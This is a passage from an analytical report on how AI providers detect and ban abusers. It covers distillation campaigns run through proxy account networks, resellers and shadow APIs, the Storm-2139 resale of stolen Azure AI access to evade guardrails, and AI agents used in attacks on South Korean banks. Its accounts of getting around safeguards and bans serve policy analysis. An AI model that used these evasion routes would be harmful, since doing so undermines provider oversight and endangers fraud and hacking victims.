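Most cases start with software. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a type of content, check requests for signs of abuse. Other tools look for patterns across accounts, such as many accounts connecting from the same addresses, sharing a payment card or sending requests at the same moments. Providers also act on tips. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists both automated detection and user reports, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* adds outside partners and public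 information as sources.

Investigators then review the flagged activity to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they are. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and sometimes informs governments, other companies or the public. In milder cases, the company may only send a warning. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on the amount of violating traffic across the customer's whole account.

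Identifying the organisation behind a group of accounts lets a provider ban them together and helps it spot people who return after a ban. In one 2026 biology case, a reseller's account had a randomly generated email address and connected through anonymising servers in the United States. Anthropic traced the account operator's logins to proxies (relay servers that hide a user's location) that a banned group of accounts had also used.

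The content of a conversation often isn't enough to decide whether to ban someone. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, work that can lead to new painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so it let most of this work through. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the researchers' accounts because they had evaded its ban on use from certain countries, a rule it could enforce without guessing what they intended. The rule also covers a lot of harmless work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

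### What the threat reports count

OpenAI's threat reports describe individual cases in detail but are vague about how many accounts it banned, often using words like "cluster" instead of a number. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "a cluster" of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that ran a romance scam, very likely from Cambodia, aimed at men in Indonesia. The scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but that estimate rests on the scammers' own messages, which OpenAI could not verify. *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, that tried to sway the American debate on AI policy. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign that used fake journalists and a fake think tank.

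Google's report from early 2026 described more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract the abilities of its Gemini model, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. That figure doesn't show how many people or accounts were involved.

Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The table combines its figures for late 2024, early 2025, late 2025 and early 2026. The late 2025 appeal figures come from the copy on the website of No AI Lockout, a users' campaign.

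| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about twenty-five-fold. Appeals per ban hardly changed, so the difference isn't because people appealed more readily. Either Anthropic wrongly banned a larger share of users or its reviewers became more willing to reverse a ban.

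Anthropic's ban totals may not be comparable over time. In August 2025 its explanation of the bans cited only its usage policy, which covers harmful uses. By January 2026 it also cited the general terms of service and the rules on supported countries. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so the 11.4 million banned accounts could be mostly throwaways that resellers opened to get around the country rules. It also doesn't count how many banned users return. An abuser who opens a hundred accounts, one after another, adds a hundred bans to the total, so a high total can mean that bans aren't keeping people out.

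In one of OpenAI's cases, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of people and ran Chinese models on its own machines. OpenAI banned the account, and the main effect was that the company could no longer observe the operation through it.

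### Appeals and unexplained suspensions

Anthropic gives three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported place, and other breaches of its terms. Banned users can appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form. The company warns that replies are slower than normal and sets no deadline for them, whereas a telephone carrier must give a caller who disputes a block a status update within 24 hours. Banned users can still delete their accounts and export their data, although the violation may limit which data they get.

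Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, and its members then lose access to that workspace even if their own accounts are in good standing. They can request a review with one click, but an office that relies on Claude may have to stop work while it waits.

No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users get a form and then no reply, while a public post can sometimes make a company look again. It wants each appeal to bring a real review, a reason and a way to regain access. The group doesn't claim to know how many lockouts are mistakes. A reason that reveals how an account was detected also tells an abuser what to change, but a provider could name the rule the user broke without revealing how it found out.

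The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online hosting services to give reasons when they suspend users, and larger platforms to handle complaints. But the act covers only certain features of Claude's consumer app, according to Anthropic, so most API customers can rely only on their contract.

### Distillation in early 2026

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The controversy is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms, often through accounts opened under false names.

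In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of carrying out such attacks on Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; request data that led to specific researchers |
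| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and shared infrastructure; timing that fitted its published product plans |

Other companies had seen some of the same users on their own services, which strengthened the attribution. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so the three developers reached it through proxy services that resold access. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

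Each request could look harmless, such as Anthropic's example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst. It became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Per-account limits would miss much of this traffic. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. In a case OpenAI reported later in the year, 4,000 suspicious users sent 16,000 prompts in two days, an average of four each. A provider therefore has to compare accounts with one another, which is harder when an abuser uses several providers, because each sees only its own part of the traffic.

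Anthropic responded with new classifiers and with tools to find coordinated accounts. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most. It also gave technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic could see this only because some of the accounts were still open. As with McColo, cutting off an abuser ends the chance to watch them, but watching for too long lets the copying continue.

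In its post, Anthropic described the kinds of data it had used but did not publish the data. It also had a policy interest in the findings, which it argued supported the American limits on chip exports that it already favoured. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models.

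### Campaigns after the first bans

In its next report, in September, Anthropic named seven Chinese companies: the original three plus Alibaba, Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad), Xiaomi and SenseTime. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July, about nine times the total it had announced in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the February bans had not ended the practice.

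Alibaba's traffic came through two main groups of accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy services worked for several companies. Banning accounts used by one company could therefore interrupt another company's requests, but the proxy services stayed in business.

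Zhipu's behaviour shows how safeguards on one model can push users to others. It tried to use Anthropic's Fable model for its work on cyber abilities and gave up after the model's safeguards got in the way. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Fable's stronger protection therefore helped Anthropic somewhat, but it sent some of the work to a competitor and left a gap in Anthropic's own range, the older Claude model.

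OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts that summer to extract reasoning that the company's models normally keep hidden. OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the flaw, and tightened sign-up controls and network monitoring. It first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it said it had fully disrupted the campaign (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

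OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people working for Moonshot, but it gave no evidence and was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Johnson asked for more information, and OpenAI declined for security reasons. Anthropic had separately attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July. That makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, though the companies exchange information, so their findings aren't fully independent.

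### The American government's accusations

In April 2026 a White House memo described deliberate, industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the government planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also argued that foreign developers who depend on copying might not maintain their models' abilities as detection improves.

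In a joint advisory that September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had targeted Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They said the companies had automatically switched routes when a provider blocked them, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about this activity.

Five of the six companies were also on Anthropic's list. The agencies may have relied partly on what the AI companies told them, so this overlap is only modest confirmation. The advisory also has its dates wrong in one passage, which lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The error is a reason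 not to rely on the advisory's details, though it doesn't refute the wider accusation.

The agencies recommended three steps: monitor accounts and networks for unusual use, subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive, and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that combine many models behind one API. The second step carries a risk for honest customers, because a researcher whom the software mistakes for a copier might get worse answers without finding out, whereas someone who loses an account knows it and can appeal.

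The recommendations don't bind anyone. A bill on guidance about distillation followed in October 2026.

### What the Frontier Model Forum exchanges

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement under which its members exchange three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* sets out:

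- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members may pass on information about likely attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

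The members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and used the results to write guidance on requests with both harmless and dangerous uses. The agreement is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members send or how often a warning leads to a ban.

A warning shared through the Forum reaches only members, whereas any mail operator can consult a spam blocklist. Each member must decide what to do with the warning. The Forum hopes to try out sharing with other companies that build frontier models. Until then, a company outside the agreement must rely on published reports or its own contacts, and abusers may try it next.

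Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the work, reported that in April 2026 the three companies were using the Forum to help detect distillation. In an early use of the arrangement, OpenAI told the Forum that the flaw behind its July case also existed in other companies' models. Sharing such a flaw takes the sender little effort and spares the others the work of discovering it, so it resembles the best-shot good in the blocklist example.

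#### Copying and harm to the public

The companies share information about more than the copying of their products. The Forum's agreement covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers a year before the distillation work became known. Anthropic argues that copying also endangers the public, because a distilled model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards.

Ordinary fraud and harassment get less attention. The Forum doesn't name romance scams, fake investment sites or sexual deepfakes among its dangers, although a scammer who attacks a model's safeguards might fall under "threats". Providers can still warn each other directly. After finding the dating-app studio that used Claude for its invented people, Anthropic alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and told Apple and Google about the apps. It also published some of the studio's web domains so that others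 could look for them. These steps were useful, but they depended on Anthropic noticing the case and choosing to follow it up.

Providers have a stronger incentive to cooperate against copying than against scams. Copiers target the companies' most valuable product, several providers face the same few copiers, and the American government wants the companies to cooperate. Scam victims are scattered and often never learn which model wrote the messages, so a provider that warns its competitors about a scammer mostly protects the public and gains little itself.

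#### Antitrust and privacy limits

Sharing information about customers can create antitrust risks for competitors. A warning that certain addresses are sending attacks raises few problems, especially if each company decides for itself how to respond. An agreement to refuse a named customer looks more like a boycott. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

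Congress gave firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted sharing cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. Companies first had to remove personal details that they knew were unrelated to the threat. The act clearly covers information about hacking, but it excludes conduct that merely violates a consumer service's terms, so it may not cover some distillation. It also may not protect sharing information about a romance scam conducted through ordinary messages, which isn't an attack on a computer system. The act expired in September 2025, and Congress then revived it only temporarily.

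AI companies were unsure in 2026 what antitrust guidance allowed them to share and wanted clearer direction from the government, according to The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*. The claim deserves some caution because The Slop News is a minor site that seems to be repeating Bloomberg's reporting. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI.

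European privacy law often treats an IP address as personal data, although it recognises fraud prevention as a reason for using such data. Conversations are more sensitive than IP addresses, as the distillation cases showed. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and that the requests contained names, company documents and working passwords. If Anthropic had sent those logs to a competitor as evidence of copying, it would have exposed people who had never chosen to use Claude.

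### Identity checks and regional bars

Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that use its API to verify themselves before using some advanced models. A person had to show an official identity document from a country where OpenAI offers the API, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator who wanted 5,000 verified organisations at once would need 5,000 people's documents. OpenAI tightened sign-up again after the July 2026 campaign.

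By September 2026, Anthropic's systems could require users to prove their identity after signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and the company banned those who failed to do so. This spares most customers the check but misses abusers who raise no suspicion. OpenAI's rule applies before any sign of abuse, so it also puts off honest developers who don't want to hand over a passport or who live in an ineligible country.

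Neither approach helps much when the abuser uses somebody else's account. In 2026 criminals suspected of links to the hacking group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI login key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company would probably have passed any identity check. Providers can catch this kind of abuse only by watching for changes in how an account is used, and closing the account also cuts off the company whose key was stolen.

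In September 2025 Anthropic went beyond checking individuals and barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries such as China. It argued that such companies could face legal demands to help their governments and could use Claude to develop competing models. However, ownership is hard to verify through a chain of holding companies, and customers in the 2026 campaigns used false names to get around the earlier restrictions.

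### Who gains from a ban

An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that its 2025 ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is strong evidence that a provider will sometimes give up paying customers voluntarily. But the rule also protects Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers and supports its case for export controls, so it isn't evidence that the company would give up as much revenue to stop ordinary scams.

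The cost of a ban to the provider depends partly on how the customer pays. API customers usually pay for each request, so a provider loses income when it bans one who pays promptly. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, and the security agencies found that Chinese developers had bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Shared accounts can cost more to serve than they bring in, and the provider then saves money by closing them.

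For OpenAI, as for Anthropic, banning users who copy its models protects the product it sells. Stopping a covert influence campaign benefits OpenAI less directly. It may avoid bad publicity or new regulation, but it alone pays the investigators, while other providers share the benefit of the industry's improved reputation. The company has still kept publishing such cases, which suggests that reputation matters to it. Without totals, readers cannot compare the effort it puts into the two kinds of abuse.

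Google has more mixed interests because it sells Gemini, rents out servers and runs an app store. The dating-app studio kept part of its system on Google's cloud and had designed its apps to evade Google's store reviewers. Banning such a customer costs Google hosting fees and its share of app sales, as well as any model revenue. But Google can also see more of a scheme than a company that sells only a model, if its businesses share information.

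In September 2026 The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an industry standards body. The talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Such a body could write a common standard for identity checks, warnings to other providers and appeals, much like Varian's standard of due care. However, the reported discussions concerned the technology itself, and testing a model before release is a separate job from policing its customers. If only the three largest companies followed a standard, abusers could still use other providers.

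## Resellers of model access and open-weight models

An account ban stops an abuser only if the abuser has no other route to the model and no good substitute for it. Someone OpenAI has banned may still be able to use GPT models through a cloud company's marketplace or a router, which forwards requests to many providers. They may also buy access from an unofficial reseller, use a login key stolen from a paying company, or download an open-weight model and run it without a provider.

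### One request through a reseller

Suppose a model provider has banned a scammer, who now turns to an unofficial reseller for help with writing messages. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. The scammer pays the reseller, often through a personal payment account, and receives a login key that works only on the reseller's service.
2. The scammer's software sends the request to the reseller instead of the model provider.
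3. The reseller's software checks that the scammer has credit left, picks one of the reseller's own accounts and forwards the request under that account's key.
4. The provider's classifiers check the request. If they find nothing wrong, the model answers and the provider charges the reseller's account.
5. The reseller passes the answer back and deducts the price from the scammer's credit.

The reseller knows the scammer's payment details and network address and can read everything the scammer sends. The provider can read the request too, but receives it mixed with requests from the reseller's other customers. If the provider refuses the request, the reseller can try another company's model, as the life sciences platform did.

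On a marketplace, the cloud company usually bills the customer and may run the model on its own machines, so the model's developer may never see the request. The chain can be longer, for example when a small reseller buys from a router that buys from a cloud company. Each company then knows only its direct customer. Telephone carriers have the same problem, but they must respond to requests to trace a call's source, and American sellers of model access have no comparable duty.

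| Route to the model | Who may know the end user | Who can read the request | Who can cut off that user alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company | The cloud company, and sometimes the developer | The cloud company |
| Router | The router | The router and the provider | The router |
| Unofficial reseller | The reseller | The reseller and the provider | The reseller |
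| Stolen key | Probably nobody | The provider | The key's owner or the provider, by cancelling the key |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The table assumes that the end user is the seller's direct customer. If the customer is a company with its own users, that company comes between the seller and the end user.

### What official sellers ask of their customers

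The number of official sellers is growing. Microsoft's Azure was once the only cloud that offered OpenAI's models, but Amazon's Bedrock marketplace added them on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Joins Amazon Bedrock After New Agreement With Microsoft*. Bedrock also carries Claude, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models, as The Next Web reported. A customer who loses an account with one seller can probably get one from another unless the sellers compare names.

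Sellers mainly control their customers by contract. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to break its policies or to let their own users break them. Databricks, a data company that also offers AI models, includes a 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* in its documentation, so people who use a GPT model through Databricks face much the same list of forbidden uses as OpenAI's direct customers. Such clauses give a seller grounds to close an account, but they don't show how hard the seller looks for violations or how carefully it checks who its customers are.

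Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, compared documented sales channels with what they call shadow APIs, meaning unofficial resellers that hide where their access comes from and serve countries where the provider doesn't sell. A documented channel belongs to a company that anyone can verify, publishes its terms and privacy policy, invoices business customers and sells only in authorised regions. A shadow API typically belongs to an individual who takes payment through a personal Alipay or WeChat account, and it often has no legal documents. Zhang and colleagues did not class the router OpenRouter as a shadow API, because OpenRouter discloses where it sends requests.

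A ban is a bigger setback for a business that buys through a marketplace, which has a billing record and a company name to lose, than for a shadow API's customer, who can start again with another small payment.

### Measurements of the unofficial market

Zhang and colleagues looked for shadow APIs in the public code of 2,113 papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of these papers, 92 used a language model through an API, and the code for 21 of those sent requests to at least one shadow API. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the addresses of these shadow APIs, added any new ones it found, and repeated the search until it found no more. The final list had 17 services, which 187 papers had used.

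Scammers don't publish their code, so this method is a poor way to estimate how many of them use resellers. The count of 17 services is a minimum. The method does show that buying from resellers is ordinary enough for academics to do it openly. Most of the researchers worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access.

Eleven of the 17 services ran on free software for pooling and redistributing access to models, so opening one probably takes little skill. Individuals without a verifiable identity operated 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. A provider that wants to pursue such a reseller therefore often has no company to write to or sue. Four of the services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished the paper.

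Buyers may not get the model they pay for. The team tested 24 combinations of service and model at three of the resellers, using a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its characteristic answers. Eleven failed the test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of medical questions correctly when accessed through Google, but about 37 per cent through the three resellers. Fingerprinting gives probabilistic evidence, and the results can't be extended to the other 14 services. Still, the results suggest that an abuser who gets around a ban this way may receive a weaker model. The safeguards may differ too, since scores for harmful answers ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice as high.

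Resellers sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models at far below the official price. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column based on reporting by The Information, gives the price in its headline as 10 per cent of the official one. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives a range of 5 to 30 per cent for some platforms. The Korean column also reports that six of about 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district were selling such access.

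A reseller that charges a tenth of the official price would lose 90 cents on every dollar's worth of access if it paid that price itself. It must therefore be getting access for less, for example through shared subscriptions or stolen cards, or supplying a cheaper model. A provider has a financial reason to close down a reseller it loses money on, but not one that pays in full, even if that reseller's customers commit fraud.

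### OpenAI's approval rule

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI changed its rules for resellers. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require anyone who operates a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, to first obtain the company's review and approval. This covers a website that sells GPT access by the request. An application that merely uses a model to power its own features, such as a travel website with a GPT chatbot, doesn't need approval for that reason alone. It is less clear whether products in between need approval, such as a chat app that passes nearly everything its users type straight to the model.

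The policy doesn't list criteria for approval or set a deadline for OpenAI's decision. The company's announcement added that partners must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Partners must also coordinate enforcement with OpenAI, which Huxiu takes to mean that if one reseller bans a user, the others should too. Huxiu connects this with the SafetyID, a label that a reseller can attach to each end user's requests. These labels could let OpenAI act against one user without closing the reseller's whole account. However, the reseller assigns the labels, so a dishonest reseller could give a banned user a new label.

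OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) explains that existing agreements still apply, including any express permission in them. So a cloud company that already has a contract to sell the models probably has little new to do.

Until October 2022, OpenAI required developers to get its approval before launching an application. They also had to register their applications until that November, when the company switched to monitoring for violations. The new rule brings back prior approval, but only for intermediaries. There are far fewer intermediaries than applications, so OpenAI can examine each one more closely. The FCC made the same argument when it proposed that telephone carriers vet each other.

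OpenAI's rule probably matters least for the resellers that cause the most trouble. Providers' terms already prohibited reselling login keys, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a shadow API that ignored the old terms can ignore the new ones. The rule has more effect on companies that operate openly. Huxiu gives the example of b.ai, a platform less than six months old that belongs to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun and has more than two million users. Users can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously, which makes it hard to investigate violations or keep banned users out. Huxiu concludes that b.ai must either change its business or give up GPT models. Without GPT models, it can still sell other companies' models to the same anonymous customers.

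Huxiu also sees a commercial motive, because cheap resellers take business from OpenAI. In its view, OpenAI could easily have eliminated them but prefers to keep some because they reach customers it can't easily serve, take on small and risky accounts, and can watch for distillation. Anthropic's experience casts doubt on how easy this would be, since proxy services replaced each account it banned. Huxiu more convincingly suggests that large routers such as OpenRouter will benefit, because they can afford the compliance work and smaller competitors may not be able to.

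This is a private rule enforced by cutting off access, like Google's and Yahoo's rules for bulk email senders. The penalty is weaker for resellers, because one that loses GPT models can offer Claude, Gemini or a Chinese model instead, while a shop can't replace its customers' Gmail addresses. It would be much heavier if the other large providers adopted the same rule. Anthropic's policy update, in force from 12 November, concerned customers instead of resellers, and the company called it a clarification of its existing regional limits.

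### Storm-2139 and the resale of stolen access

Resellers can sell access through other people's accounts. A group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected login credentials that Azure customers had left exposed in public sources and used them to reach generative AI services. Its members then altered what the services could do and sold the access, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Buyers also received instructions for making harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025).

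As with the stolen key linked to ShinyHunters, an identity check on Azure's customers would not have caught this. The customers could have cancelled their keys if they had known the keys were exposed.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 over abuse that July and August. Seven were customers of an illegal service, according to an Ars Technica report cited in a reader comment on Schneier (2025), *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*. The court kept the complaint sealed until January 2025. It also granted a temporary restraining order that allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, according to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services*.

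In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but did not publish their names, according to Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits*. Microsoft said it wanted to stop the defendants, dismantle the operation and deter others.

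A lawsuit can go further than a ban because it reaches the people who build and sell the tools. Seizing a reseller's website also interrupts service to all its customers at once. But Microsoft's suit came about four months after the abuse it described, and an American court has little power over a developer in Iran. Microsoft had its own reasons to pay for the case, since the group was exploiting its paying customers. Few smaller companies could afford to do the same, and the makers of open-weight models would have no stolen account to sue over.

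### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean banks and other lenders. The breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). The American security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

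CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a single Internet address. Servers that the attacker controlled had folders open to anyone, and these held settings and records of AI sessions. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, lists the tools that CrowdStrike found:

- ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that uses AI to test systems for security weaknesses, did most of the work of breaking in.
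- DeepSeek v4.1-flash was the main model behind ARTEX.
- GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, powered additional sessions of Claude Code.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a program that can also work with other companies' models.

Coker also reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find buyers for the stolen data, but it isn't clear how much of this reached Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that some Claude Code sessions ran on GLM and Grok, and that the reporting doesn't identify the model behind the others.

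Several companies could have cut off part of the attacker's access to models. DeepSeek could have refused the requests, but CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, so DeepSeek would have seen the reseller's account rather than the attacker's. The reseller could have dropped the attacker if it had looked at the traffic and been willing to lose the sale. xAI could have closed whatever account supplied Grok. Anthropic could have refused any requests that reached Claude, but closing an account would not have stopped Claude Code sessions that ran on other models. The attacker was already using at least three models, so losing one would probably have caused only a short delay. Stopping the campaign through the providers would have required several of them to act within days, and two of them are Chinese companies over which American and South Korean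 regulators have little influence.

The developer of ARTEX withdrew it after the attacks and said there would be no further public versions or support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). People who had already downloaded the program can presumably keep using it.

The attacker carelessly typed personal details into an AI session, and CrowdStrike concluded from them, with moderate confidence, that the person may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. The newsletter writer Maureen Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, because the suspect wasn't hiding (Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*). This is a good argument about finding the attacker afterwards but a weaker one about prevention, since an identity check takes place before the customer can use the model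 and might have deterred this one. However, the check would have had to be run by DeepSeek's reseller, which isn't bound by American providers' rules.

Better security at the banks was another possible defence, besides blocking by AI companies. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that a CrowdStrike executive blamed the banks' weak security for letting the attacker in. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korean authorities were considering looser rules on keeping banks' networks separate, so that banks could use more AI in their defences. Under Varian's principle of fining whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, the banks might be the ones to fine in this case.

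### Whether open-weight models make bans futile

People who think provider bans are largely futile can cite the bank attacks. DeepSeek and Zhipu have released many of their models as open weights, so an attacker who lost access to their services could probably continue with a downloaded copy. Some abusers already do this, including those behind the covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. On this view, bans and identity checks mostly burden honest users, because determined abusers move elsewhere.

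Defenders of bans answer that abusers still lose the strongest models. The unofficial market supports this claim, since its customers go to trouble and take risks to get American models when they could download others for free. Some of that demand comes from researchers who need to test a particular model, so it overstates the difference in quality. Zhipu's employees provide better evidence, because they sought out Claude for work on cyber abilities even though their company develops its own GLM models.

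A ban hurts an abusive user more when the gap between the banned model and the best substitute is larger. Suppose a fraudster earns $1,000 a month with the strongest model and $900 with an open-weight model that costs $50 a month to run. A ban that works everywhere costs the fraudster $150 a month. A hacker who earns $1,000 with the strongest model but only $200 with the same open-weight model loses $850.

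If an unofficial reseller offers the strongest model at the old price, but its outages and swapped models cost each customer $100 a month, the fraudster's loss falls from $150 to $100 and the hacker's from $850 to $100. Closing the reseller would therefore hurt the hacker far more. Bans can do little about simple scam messages, which older models write well enough, but they may matter a great deal for difficult attacks until open-weight models catch up.

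Avis worries that regulators will use the bank attacks as an excuse to blame open source, although the attacker combined free tools with commercial ones. Restricting open-weight models would hurt legitimate users whose needs a provider's service can't always meet. In October 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, an open-weight model for public bodies and industrial companies that want to keep their data out of American and Chinese clouds.

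An open-weight model can be free to download but not free to run. Kolibri, for example, has 78 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Even at one byte each, they fill about 78 gigabytes of memory, several times what an ordinary graphics card holds. An abuser without suitable hardware has to rent it or pay a company that hosts open-weight models, and either provider can refuse service.

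## Cloud and chip-rental companies, from voluntary checks to licensing

Compute providers range from giants such as Amazon to small firms that rent chips by the hour to anyone with a working payment card. Until November 2026, American law mostly let these companies decide how closely to check their customers. The first of two main attempts to change this, a 2024 proposal, would have made American providers identify every foreign customer, however small. The second, the November 2026 rule, requires a licence to supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries.

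### What a compute provider can learn

Heim and colleagues explained that a compute provider sees accounts and machines but usually not the customer's files. It can still learn a fair amount from its ordinary business records.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and company papers | Who opened the account, and perhaps who owns the company | Whether the account holder is acting for somebody else |
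| Payment | Where the money comes from, and whether several accounts share a card | What the customer wants the chips for |
| Chip-hours | How large a job is and roughly how much computation it uses | Whether the model writes scam messages or customer-service replies |
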